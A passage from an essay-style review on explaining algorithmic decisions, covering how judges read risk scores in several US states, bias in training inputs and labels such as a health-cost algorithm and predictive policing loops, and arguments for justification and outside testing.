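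This is therefore only weak evidence of selective adherence by individual judges, but it supports the argument from interpretation in another way. A judge could have explained their reasoning to a Black defendant sincerely and consistently without the defendant learning that judges elsewhere were releasing people with the same score. Kentucky required judges who overrode the recommendation to give a reason, but in practice a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

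### Judges and young offenders in Virginia

In 2002 courts across Virginia began to use a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. Judges receive a cover sheet with the recommended range of sentences and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the score is low enough. The score is on a later page, and the documents never give a probability of reoffending.

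Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who narrowly qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tick therefore influenced judges, but they still locked up more than half of those with one.

Much of the disagreement was about age. The score counts youth as a strong sign of risk because young people reoffend more, while judges have long seen it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After courts adopted the score, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' sentences also grew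 12% longer relative to those of older defendants, compared with an estimated 53% under full compliance.

These judges were pursuing an aim that the model did not include, not simply misreading its output. The legislature wanted to reserve prison for the most dangerous offenders, while the judges also cared about what people deserved. Tschiatschek and colleagues expect such conflicts between those who choose an algorithm and those who apply it, who may not know each other's goals. The score produced no robust fall in reoffending, and its influence seemed to fade over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

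Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score widened racial gaps across the state, but the gap in sentences between Black and white defendants grew in the courts that responded most to the score. It grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This harsher sentencing is closer to selective adherence than anything in the Kentucky data.

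This approach also needs some explanation of the model, because a judge has to know what went into a score to interpret it properly. Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warn that age often weighs heavily in risk scores and that this is not made fully clear. A judge who sees "high risk" may imagine a hardened offender when the main reason for the score is that the defendant is 19. The judge may then count youth against the defendant without realising it or weighing it against the argument for leniency.

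### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Judges in many American counties receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for age and eight facts about criminal history. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own table for turning them into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA. They could calculate its recommendation in every case, so they also knew how often the judge agreed with it even without seeing it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,891 cases. Imai and colleagues report a similar trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges decide from written documents without a hearing.

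The table uses figures from both papers. The second and third rows are shares of the cases in which the PSA gave that advice.

| | Wisconsin, advice hidden | Wisconsin, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| PSA advised release without payment, judge required cash | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| PSA advised against release without payment, judge allowed it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

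The second column shows that the judge's decisions matched the PSA's advice in three quarters of cases, but they would have matched in 70% of cases without it. Showing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points in Wisconsin and by about 6 in Utah. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence of automation bias unless we also know what people would have decided on their own.

The judges also departed from the PSA in opposite directions. The Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient than the advice, and the Utah judges were much harsher. Local tables and different kinds of defendants may account for some of this. Even so, when judges saw a recommendation to release a defendant without payment, those in Utah still demanded cash in 72% of cases, while the Wisconsin judge did so in 11%. A full explanation of how the PSA adds up its points would be almost the same for defendants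 in both states.

Seeing the PSA did not make the Wisconsin judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly because more people who would have caused no trouble would have had to pay cash bail. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores, but found no substantial effect on racial differences. If the result for women and men held up, it would be a clear case of selective adherence, but it rested on preliminary data, and the researchers called it only suggestive.

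Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from studies like these that risk scores have had modest effects in court and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. This may not apply to people with less independence and time than judges. Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have made less effort as their system improved, and the English police officers whose risk tool the EDPS examined frequently followed it. Albright also cites research on US immigration officers, who released half as many detainees after their agency removed recommendations to release from its software. The agency changed the software's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

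### What the explanation would contain

Suppose the loan officer in the earlier example had to explain the refusal. The officer would report that the screen showed the words "high risk" without the estimate behind them. The officer took the words to mean that the applicant would probably default, although most such applicants repay. The officer looked at the applicant's income, which was steady, but did not ask about the recent move. The officer followed the warning because nothing in the file seemed unusual enough to justify an exception. The bank would add that its officers lend to 12% of applicants with this warning, while this officer had lent to none of the last 20 such applicants.

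The applicant could use almost every part of this. They could ask for someone else to look at the case, because the officer had misunderstood the label, and they could explain the move. The comparison with colleagues might suggest that the officer was not really exercising judgement, which also matters to whether the decision was solely automated. But if every officer had a 12% chance of lending after a warning, an officer would still make no loans in 20 cases about 8% of the time (0.88^20), and in 50 cases less than 0.2% of the time. The bank would also have to check that the officer's applicants were similar to other officers' applicants.

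The ICO asks for something close to this when it tells organisations to clarify how they applied a statistical result to the individual, including that person's circumstances. It does not ask for the comparison with colleagues, which the Kentucky results suggest is a serious omission. The comparison has some legal weight in the United States. Garrett and Monahan cite a federal appeals court that agreed bail in Harris County, Texas, was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

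Existing rules do not always require an explanation for the most important choices. Judges in Virginia must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But when a defendant is marked as low-risk, the guidelines allow a lighter sentence in addition to the usual ones, so a judge who sends that defendant to prison is still within them and does not have to write anything. It may also be unclear whose interpretation of the score mattered. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors had the risk scores while they negotiated. A judge who approved the agreed sentence might be able to say little about how the score had affected it.

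### When nobody reads the output

Supporters of this view can argue that there is an interpretation to explain even when the bank's computer refuses every applicant above the 0.35 cutoff without involving an officer, because whoever set the threshold interpreted the output in advance. By the earlier comparison of gains and losses, a threshold of 0.35 makes sense if a good loan earns the bank about 54% of what a bad one costs it. An applicant or a regulator could ask the bank whether its loans earn that much and, if not, why it chose 0.35. Officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly decided beforehand to treat an average of someone's yearly income as evidence of a debt. The argument also applies when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. Lenders relied so heavily on scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA that the EU's highest court treated the scoring itself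 as a decision.

This reply works, but it concedes part of the original argument. With a fixed threshold, two applicants with the same output always receive the same result, so there is no difference in treatment that interpretation could explain. The bank can explain its threshold once, in public, and the applicant then mostly needs to know how the model arrived at 0.40 and whether the file was correct.

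### Whether people can explain their own reasons

A more serious difficulty is that people often do not know why they made a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give several examples. Judges setting bail have claimed to weigh the charges, criminal record, employment and local ties, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of three quarters of the participants. American federal courts have used tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but only two of the factors seemed to affect the results. If the loan officer's account is equally unreliable, the applicant may contest a reason that had no influence on the decision. Babic and Cohen raise a similar concern about post-hoc explanations of models.

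But some of the explanation does not depend on the officer's memory. The bank's computer can record what the screen showed and which documents the officer opened. The bank can calculate how often each officer overrides a warning, and it could hide the warning in a random sample of cases, as the Wisconsin researchers did, to measure its effect. Statistical analysis can even identify reasons that nobody has stated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm they were overriding. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. This sort of evidence can describe a judge's habits well, but it cannot establish what moved the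 judge in a particular case, which is usually what the defendant wants to know.

Zerilli and colleagues ask whether people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Buijsman discusses London's version of this argument, which is about medicine. Doctors prescribe many treatments without knowing why they work, so London sees no reason to reject an accurate system because it cannot be explained, especially if the loss of accuracy would harm patients. If a court accepts "flight risk" as an explanation from a judge, it is hard to see why the defendant should be given a full account of a model's calculations.

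The same comparison can also support stricter demands on people. Critics of COMPAS want to see every term of its formula but have shown less interest in the judge who reads the score, even though the judge may have more influence on the result. Anyone who thinks a defendant deserves the real reasons should want them for both the score and the judge's decision. If the reasons people give are too unreliable to be worth collecting, that is an argument for testing how people use the output instead of assuming they use it well.

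Buijsman accepts that human decisions are imperfect but rejects London's conclusion, because an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when people rely on it badly. On Buijsman's view, an organisation must be able to explain the decision, and it may use an opaque model as long as the people it supports can explain their decisions without referring to the model. This would rule out arrangements in which staff merely check a computer's conclusions, and organisations would not have to explain a complex model. The Kentucky labels are a problem for this proposal. A judge there could have sincerely defended a money bail by citing the charge and the defendant's record, without mentioning the risk level. Yet near the line between low and moderate risk, the label alone changed about one decision in ten.

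## The case for examining the inputs for bias

In the 1980s, a British medical school with many more applicants than places developed a computer program to help sort them. The program was trained on admission files from earlier years, when staff had made the choices, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, cites the British Medical Journal's conclusion that the program had introduced no new prejudice and had only reproduced the prejudice in the staff's decisions.

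The program was good by the usual measure, because its decisions matched the staff's. If the labels record unfair decisions, a rule that copies the unfairness has the smallest error, so better programming would only have copied it more closely. Faulty case data can also make a single decision unfair, as the wrongly recorded missed payment did in the loan example. People who would start with the inputs therefore argue that an explanation of the model can be true and complete and still leave out why a decision was unfair.

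In 2021, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a German research institute, published *What to explain when explaining is difficult?*, a primer by Asghari, Birner and colleagues. They call transparency about inputs a "core requirement" for reducing bias, and they doubt that post-hoc explanations can reach its root cause. They want developers to document how they gathered, prepared and labelled their data.

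The main example is a Finnish man whom the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan although he had no bad credit record. The company first told him it had no duty to give reasons. An investigation then found that it had relied on group statistics, and that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a city or spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. His income and his own credit rating had played no part. In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a fine of 100,000 euros if it continued. To see what was wrong, the man needed only a list of the facts about him that the company had used and ignored, not a formula.

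### How inputs go wrong

A wrong entry about one person, such as the missed payment recorded in error, is the simplest kind of fault. That person is often the best placed to notice it, if the organisation shows them the entries.

An unrepresentative sample is harder to see. Drivers in Boston used a smartphone app called Street Bump to send the city data about the condition of its roads. If fewer people in poor districts own smartphones, the city receives fewer reports from those districts and repairs fewer of their roads. A resident can see the pothole outside the house, but cannot see that reports are missing from the whole neighbourhood. (Boston knew about the problem and tried to correct for it.)

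Choosing the wrong label can disadvantage a group even if every record is accurate. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer employees may live further from the city centre and be late more often because of traffic. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a model trained on this label will rank them lower, however good their work is. The medical school had a related problem because it treated past decisions as a record of who deserved a place.

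Proxies cause trouble because facts that help to predict an outcome can also reveal a protected trait. A lender that never records race may still use postcodes, which are strongly correlated with race in many American cities. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) gives a less obvious example. Suppose aggressive drivers and members of some minority both like red cars. An insurer that charges more for red cars will then charge that minority more, including its careful drivers, even if the field for ethnicity is deleted from its data.

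An affected person may know that the insurer asked about the colour of their car, and may suspect why. But someone has to compare many customers to show that the colour stands in for ethnicity. Finding bias from samples, labels or past unfair decisions also requires comparing many people. The Finnish applicant learned about the group statistics only because an official investigated. Asghari and colleagues therefore want organisations to address some explanations to advocates, such as patients' associations, who could learn to read the documentation and look for faults that affect their members.

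### Police records that create more police records

Inputs can also become biased after an organisation starts to use a system, because the system's decisions determine what the organisation records next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two districts. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The officer chooses where to go at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded in each district.

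If the officer starts by dividing visits equally, B will supply 11/21 of the new records, or about 52.4%. That is also B's true share of the crime, so the police would do well to stop adjusting there. But if they now make 52.4% of their visits to B, it will supply about 54.8% of the next batch, because B has slightly more crime and also receives more visits. With n_A and n_B crimes on record, the chance that the next one comes from B is

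(0.11 × n_B) / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, rather than reflecting the equal rates.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since those records do not depend on where the officer goes. Under the paper's formula, if such reports carry a tenth of the weight, A receives about 38% of the visits although it has about 48% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the inputs, without altering the model, can let the system learn the true rates. This is good support for examining the inputs, although it comes from mathematics and simulation rather than from a police force. An earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac, which used drug crime records from Oakland and the commercial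 program PredPol, also repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods.

Lenders and employers have a milder version of this problem, because they never see how the people they turned away would have done. If a bank wrongly refuses a whole group, nobody can detect this from the bank's own records, however many cases they examine. Detecting it requires evidence that the system did not produce, such as data from a lender with different rules.

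### When cost stands in for illness

Suppose a health system offers extra nursing to patients whose care it expects to cost at least 10,000 next year. Two groups have equal medical need, but the members of one receive only 70% of the spending for the same need, perhaps because they live far from clinics or distrust doctors. If we measure need by what full treatment would cost, then for this group

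predicted cost = 0.7 × need

Members of the second group qualify only if their need is at least 10,000 / 0.7, or about 14,286. A patient with a need of 12,000 gets the extra nursing in the first group but not in the second, where their predicted cost is 8,400.

The model in this example predicts cost perfectly, so a more accurate one would not help. An explanation of its internals would list diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, which all seem relevant, but not the patient's group. The fault is in the label, because the health system wanted to identify ill patients but the model was trained to predict cost.

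In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues) reported the same fault in a commercial product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether they would benefit from the programme.

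At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

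To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% figure is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. The researchers also estimated the effect of changing the label more realistically, by training three models on the hospital's data that differed only in their labels.

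| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, and the selected patients were sicker overall. But the model became worse at finding patients whose care is expensive, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

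The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health and cost, without changing the training method or the other inputs, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The doctors who saw the scores did little to correct the problem. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, while choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%. In this case, describing how the doctors read the scores would have explained much less than describing the label.

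Still, the label was already known. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A document that only named the label would probably not have alarmed anyone. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a different measure of need, separately for each race.

### Which faults do the most harm

Discussions of biased data often concentrate on groups that are missing from it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested whether this deserves so much attention by adding faults to training data on purpose. They removed members of a disadvantaged group, or changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and tested the resulting models on data they had left alone. They measured unfairness mainly by

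gap = P(favourable prediction | favourable outcome, advantaged group) − P(favourable prediction | favourable outcome, disadvantaged group)

For a bank, this compares people who would repay and asks how much more often the model approves those in the advantaged group. Four of the eight comparisons show the range of results:

| Data and disadvantaged group | No added fault | Group absent from training | 20% of favourable labels reversed | All favourable labels reversed |
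|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

For the X-rays, a diagnosis is the favourable label because it leads to treatment. In the income data, removing 80% of the women raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09. Reversing a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman did.

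The false labels did less harm in the last two rows, where the other data about people were weaker proxies for their group. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of these proxies by training a second model to predict the protected trait, with scores from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It scored 0.93 on the income data and nearly 1 on the X-rays, but only about 0.7 on the other two datasets. A model can learn to treat a group worse only if its inputs at least roughly identify the group's members. Otherwise the false labels tend to lower its predictions for everybody.

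These results suggest that a bank should check its labels before it collects more records from a neglected group. In most of the datasets, once a fifth of the labels were wrong, leaving the group out was no worse than including it, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The finding may not extend to every kind of data. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a test in which commercial face-analysis systems had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, and suspects that developers may have trained some such systems only on pictures of white men.

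### What the applicant would receive

An explanation of the inputs for the loan refusal might include the following invented details. The model learned from 60,000 loans the bank granted between 2015 and 2021, combined with payment histories from a credit bureau. It learned to predict default, which the bank defined as three months without a payment during the first two years. The bank chose two years because waiting for every loan to end would have left it with old data. The records include nobody the bank refused and few people under 25. Some lenders report late payments as missed ones, and the bank does not know how often. For this applicant, the model used two missed payments, each with the date and the name of the lender, and one recent change of address.

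With the dates and names, the applicant could find the false entry within minutes. The rest would be more useful to an advocate or a regulator. They might ask why the bank counts as a defaulter someone who fell three months behind but later repaid everything, or how it knows its estimates are right for the kinds of people it has always refused.

Computer scientists call the general part of such a document a datasheet. The proposal that Asghari and colleagues adopt covers a dataset's purpose, contents, method of collection and recommended uses. It is intended for experts, who would have to judge whether the data suit a particular purpose and explain them to others. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, think a developer should hand over the actual training data in a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation, but that a descriptive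 overview may be enough in ordinary cases. A bank would have good reason to prefer the overview, since its training data are other customers' files.

### Bias that training adds

A model can be unfair even if its data is accurate and includes each group in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose 5% of a bank's past borrowers belong to a group whose finances follow an unusual pattern, perhaps because their work is seasonal. A rule that is wrong about half of them adds only 2.5 percentage points to the average error. If one simple rule must serve everyone, training may well produce a rule that makes these errors because it is slightly more accurate for the other 95%. To fix this, the bank would have to change what the training minimises or allow a more complicated rule.

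Language models provide more direct evidence because developers train them in stages. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They asked each copy to write about workers in 15 occupations without giving the workers' gender. After the first stage of later training, which uses example answers, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high as before. After the last stage, they were 3.14 times as high.

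But the example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, and they associated most of the 15 occupations with men. Someone who had reviewed this dataset for bias might have predicted the opposite shift. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the small surplus of female words cannot account for the change. A supporter of examining inputs could reply that the later stages used other data, including pairs of better and worse answers, and that the examples may have brought out associations from the much larger body of text used in earlier training. Both are possible, but the largest jump came in the stage whose data the researchers had checked.

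Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from that larger body of text or images, seems to matter more in another case. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traces an imbalance between male and female associations to pretraining and finds that later training amplified it. A bias may therefore start in the inputs, but they are a poor guide to its size in the finished model.

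### Unbiased by which standard?

Calling inputs biased requires an idea of what they should have been. Ntoutsi and colleagues count more than 20 definitions of fairness in computer science, and some of them conflict. For example, a hypothetical risk score with two levels can meet one definition and fail another. In both of two groups, 60% of people labelled "high risk" and 20% of those labelled "low risk" go on to reoffend, so the labels mean the same thing for everyone. But 75 of 100 people in group A are labelled high risk, compared with 25 of 100 in group B. Of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, 30 had been labelled high risk, or 60%. In group B, 10 of the 70 people who do not reoffend had been labelled high risk, or 14%.

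A defendant in group A who would not have reoffended could fairly complain about this. But giving the two groups equal error rates would make "high risk" mean something different in each. ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS disagreed mainly over which of these standards to apply. Correcting the data cannot resolve this disagreement if the groups really reoffend at different rates, though better data might show that part of the recorded difference comes from heavier policing of group A.

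The health-care algorithm was likewise fair if its purpose was to find expensive patients, but not if it was to find sick ones. Even the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues depend on such a choice. They call their test data unbiased if they added no faults to it, but the original records of arrests and incomes may already have been unfair. Explaining the inputs can still help despite this objection, because if a bank has to say which label it chose and why, people can at least argue about the choice.

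A more practical difficulty is that checking for bias may require sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had asked patients about their race, although the algorithm never used the answers. A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity cannot make this comparison. Nor can it test for proxies, because the second model must be trained on examples of the trait it predicts. Ntoutsi and colleagues add that including sensitive data can help developers build fairer models. But customers may not want to tell a lender their ethnicity or sexual orientation, and a dishonest lender could use the answers to find better proxies. It would be safer for a regulator or an independent researcher to hold this information separately from the lending system.

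### Training text too vast to review

A bank can examine 60,000 loans with ordinary statistics, but employers who screen résumés with language models depend on much larger collections of text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that the training data of one open model, OLMo 2 32B, contains about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading one document a minute, nonstop, would take about 6,000 years. The paper presents a tool that searches all of this text for passages that match a model's answer. The tool can show where a phrase may have come from, but a slight preference for one kind of name over another need not come from any particular passage.

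Most developers do not allow even this much. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how the model was pretrained. The average release met 8.9 of them. The 27 releases whose developers published the model but not the materials needed to reproduce it averaged 5.2. Twenty-three of these gave the size of the training data, but only two met the criterion for reporting its languages, and none met the criterion for reporting its subject areas. Newer releases scored lower than their predecessors in 11 of 24 comparisons and higher in six. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports gave no equivalent list.

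Researchers have tried to infer some of the missing information. A language model comes with a vocabulary of tokens, which developers build by repeatedly joining the pairs of characters or word fragments that occur together most often, so the order of the joins contains clues about the text they used. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes methods that use these clues to estimate the mix of categories in the data or how common particular words were. Such an estimate might show that a model was trained on little Portuguese, but not whether the Portuguese text was unfair to women.

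Asghari and colleagues accept that thorough documentation could limit developers to data that people can describe, which would rule out extremely large models. Some developers of smaller models already work this way. *Manacá-1B* (2026) trained a Brazilian Portuguese model on about 20 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the OLMo 2 total, and stored every portion with its source, a language tag and a quality score. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) audited its collection of pre-1918 Polish texts before training, because outsiders who examine published collections keep finding things that the builders did not report. But the Brazilian collection still has 33.7 million documents. Its records show that 73% of it is general web text and 24% is legal text, but those shares reveal little about what the text implies about nurses or engineers.

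A rejected job applicant's résumé and the prompt are much easier to inspect than the model's training data, because the employer has the résumé and wrote the prompt. When Karvonen and Marks added ordinary company details to prompts that had produced almost no gap between groups, large gaps appeared. An applicant could reasonably ask to see both the résumé and the prompt, including any instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The employer would learn more about the effect of the training data by changing the names on otherwise identical résumés than by trying to read trillions of tokens.

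## The case for demanding justification and outside testing instead

An employer can test whether a model discriminates by swapping the names on identical résumés, without describing the model, the people who use it or the data behind it. Some scholars would rely on such tests. Others would make the organisation justify its decisions by giving reasons why they were right or lawful. Both groups point out that a bank could describe exactly how it reached a refusal without showing whether it should have refused.

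### Who must justify what to whom

In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) imagine a driver who wakes up in hospital, paralysed, and asks why the car crashed. The investigator's report describes the forces that loosened the front wheel and the particles that collided at the barrier. This may all be true, but the driver wants Ford to justify why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car. Gillis and Simons think that, for a refused applicant, a technical account of a model is much like the investigator's report.

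Their aim is accountability. They consider an institution accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a penalty if they find the justification inadequate. They would make companies justify how they design and use a model, mainly to a regulator, because people often struggle with even simple disclosures and a single case seldom reveals discrimination. A 1975 law made American mortgage lenders disclose applications and their outcomes. Discrimination claims then became easier to win, because lawyers could compare decisions about many applicants.

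Gillis and Simons also warn that explanations can distract people. Suppose Facebook let users change their recorded race, home state or fondness for cats and see how their news feed responded. Users might feel they had received an answer, but they still would not know why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement.

A regulator who put Gillis and Simons's questions to the bank in the loan example would ask what its lending is meant to achieve, why it defined default as three months without payment, how it chose its training data, and how the officers' discretion affects the overall results. These questions cover the model, the interpretation and the inputs. Unlike the earlier views, this approach requires the bank to defend each choice to somebody who can penalise it. But the applicant gets no personal answer and depends on the regulator having enough staff. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving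 the Algorithm*, describe Europe's data protection authorities as badly underfunded and short of technical expertise.

### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints about models in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many or too complex for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should work. For example, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who expects advertisers to use what fruit people eat for breakfast to decide which shoes to show them. An interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends would not be inscrutable, but it could still be nonintuitive.

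Selbst and Barocas argue that people who read a model usually judge it by intuition. Intuition works well for obvious faults, such as the X-ray model's reliance on the word "portable". But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody expected, and people relying on intuition can reject a sound pattern because it seems strange or accept a false one that seems familiar.

Selbst and Barocas imagine that Black applicants sue a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses them more often than white applicants. If the law accepts only factors with an intuitive link to repayment, the lender loses if its engineer can point only to a statistical link. But the lender might win if the engineer invents a story, perhaps that people choose friends with similar finances. Selbst and Barocas would have the court examine records from the model's development as well. These might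 show that the team tried the model without the social media data and found a larger racial gap, or that it knew of more intuitive factors but thought them too expensive to measure, which is a weaker excuse.

Such records would also show what the lender was trying to do, which a description of the model would not. A credit union might send borderline cases, with estimated risks of 40% to 60%, to a loan officer for review, while a predatory lender with the same model might use those estimates to find people with few other options and charge them more.

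Selbst and Barocas still want developers to explain the model, and they accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records.

### A judge's thoughts and a judge's reasons

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies a distinction from the philosophy of science to credit scoring. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the set of reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or prejudice, but the parties expect the written judgment to give facts, law and an argument that connects them, not a description of the judge's brain activity. Górski thinks technical explanations mostly describe the discovery, for instance by telling an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection.

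Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a court that consults an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. By the same standard, the bank in the loan example would have to cite the two missed payments, name the lending rule that makes them matter, and argue that the applicant's steady income does not outweigh them. The applicant could dispute each step, probably starting with the payment that was wrongly recorded as missed.

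Górski also reports that lawyers struggled with explanations designed for developers, such as texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced a classification. This is evidence against giving technical output to people without technical training, but Górski did not test whether borrowers would do better with a legal justification.

### What giving reasons does to the person who gives them

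Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that the law demands reasons to improve decisions, help people challenge them, respect the people involved as autonomous, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Whether decisions improve depends on how the decision-maker reacts to this demand. Officials who expect to give reasons slow down, think about how colleagues or an appeal court will respond, and avoid decisions that would be hard to defend. Jurors give no reasons, but they have to deliberate with one another.

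Such pressure does not affect a model, which would return 0.40 for the loan applicant whether or not another program later explained the score. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that an explanation generated for a machine cannot improve the decision in this way. It can still strengthen authority, and they worry that a fluent explanation may lead people to trust a system without good reason. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

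The argument gives some support to those who would explain how people interpret the output. A loan officer can be embarrassed, so a duty to write down reasons may prompt the officer to open the file and ask about the recent move. This could help even if the officer's account is a poor guide to their own thinking, which weakens the objection that people do not know why they decide as they do. But it works only if the officer expects the demand and somebody reads the answer. Kentucky's judges could satisfy their duty with a few words on the phone, which cannot have put much pressure on them.

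The same reasoning applies to whoever set the bank's 0.35 threshold, because that person is human too and their choice affects every applicant. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suspect that explanations have little effect on designers and deployers, though they call for more research. But they are discussing explanations that software generates. If a regulator asked the designers for their own reasons, as Gillis and Simons propose, the designers would feel the pressure directly. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues draw mainly on legal theory and do not measure whether a duty to give reasons changes decisions. They also admit that they offer no alternative to explanations.

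### Redress and outside tests

Edwards and Veale argue that people want an explanation mainly to challenge a bad decision. Most would rather the system had worked properly or the decision had gone the other way. A right to an explanation leaves the applicant to request it, understand it and bring a challenge. Europeans have long been able to request the data that organisations hold about them, but mainly journalists and insiders use this right effectively. Edwards and Veale, like Gillis and Simons, also say that one person's case seldom reveals bias.

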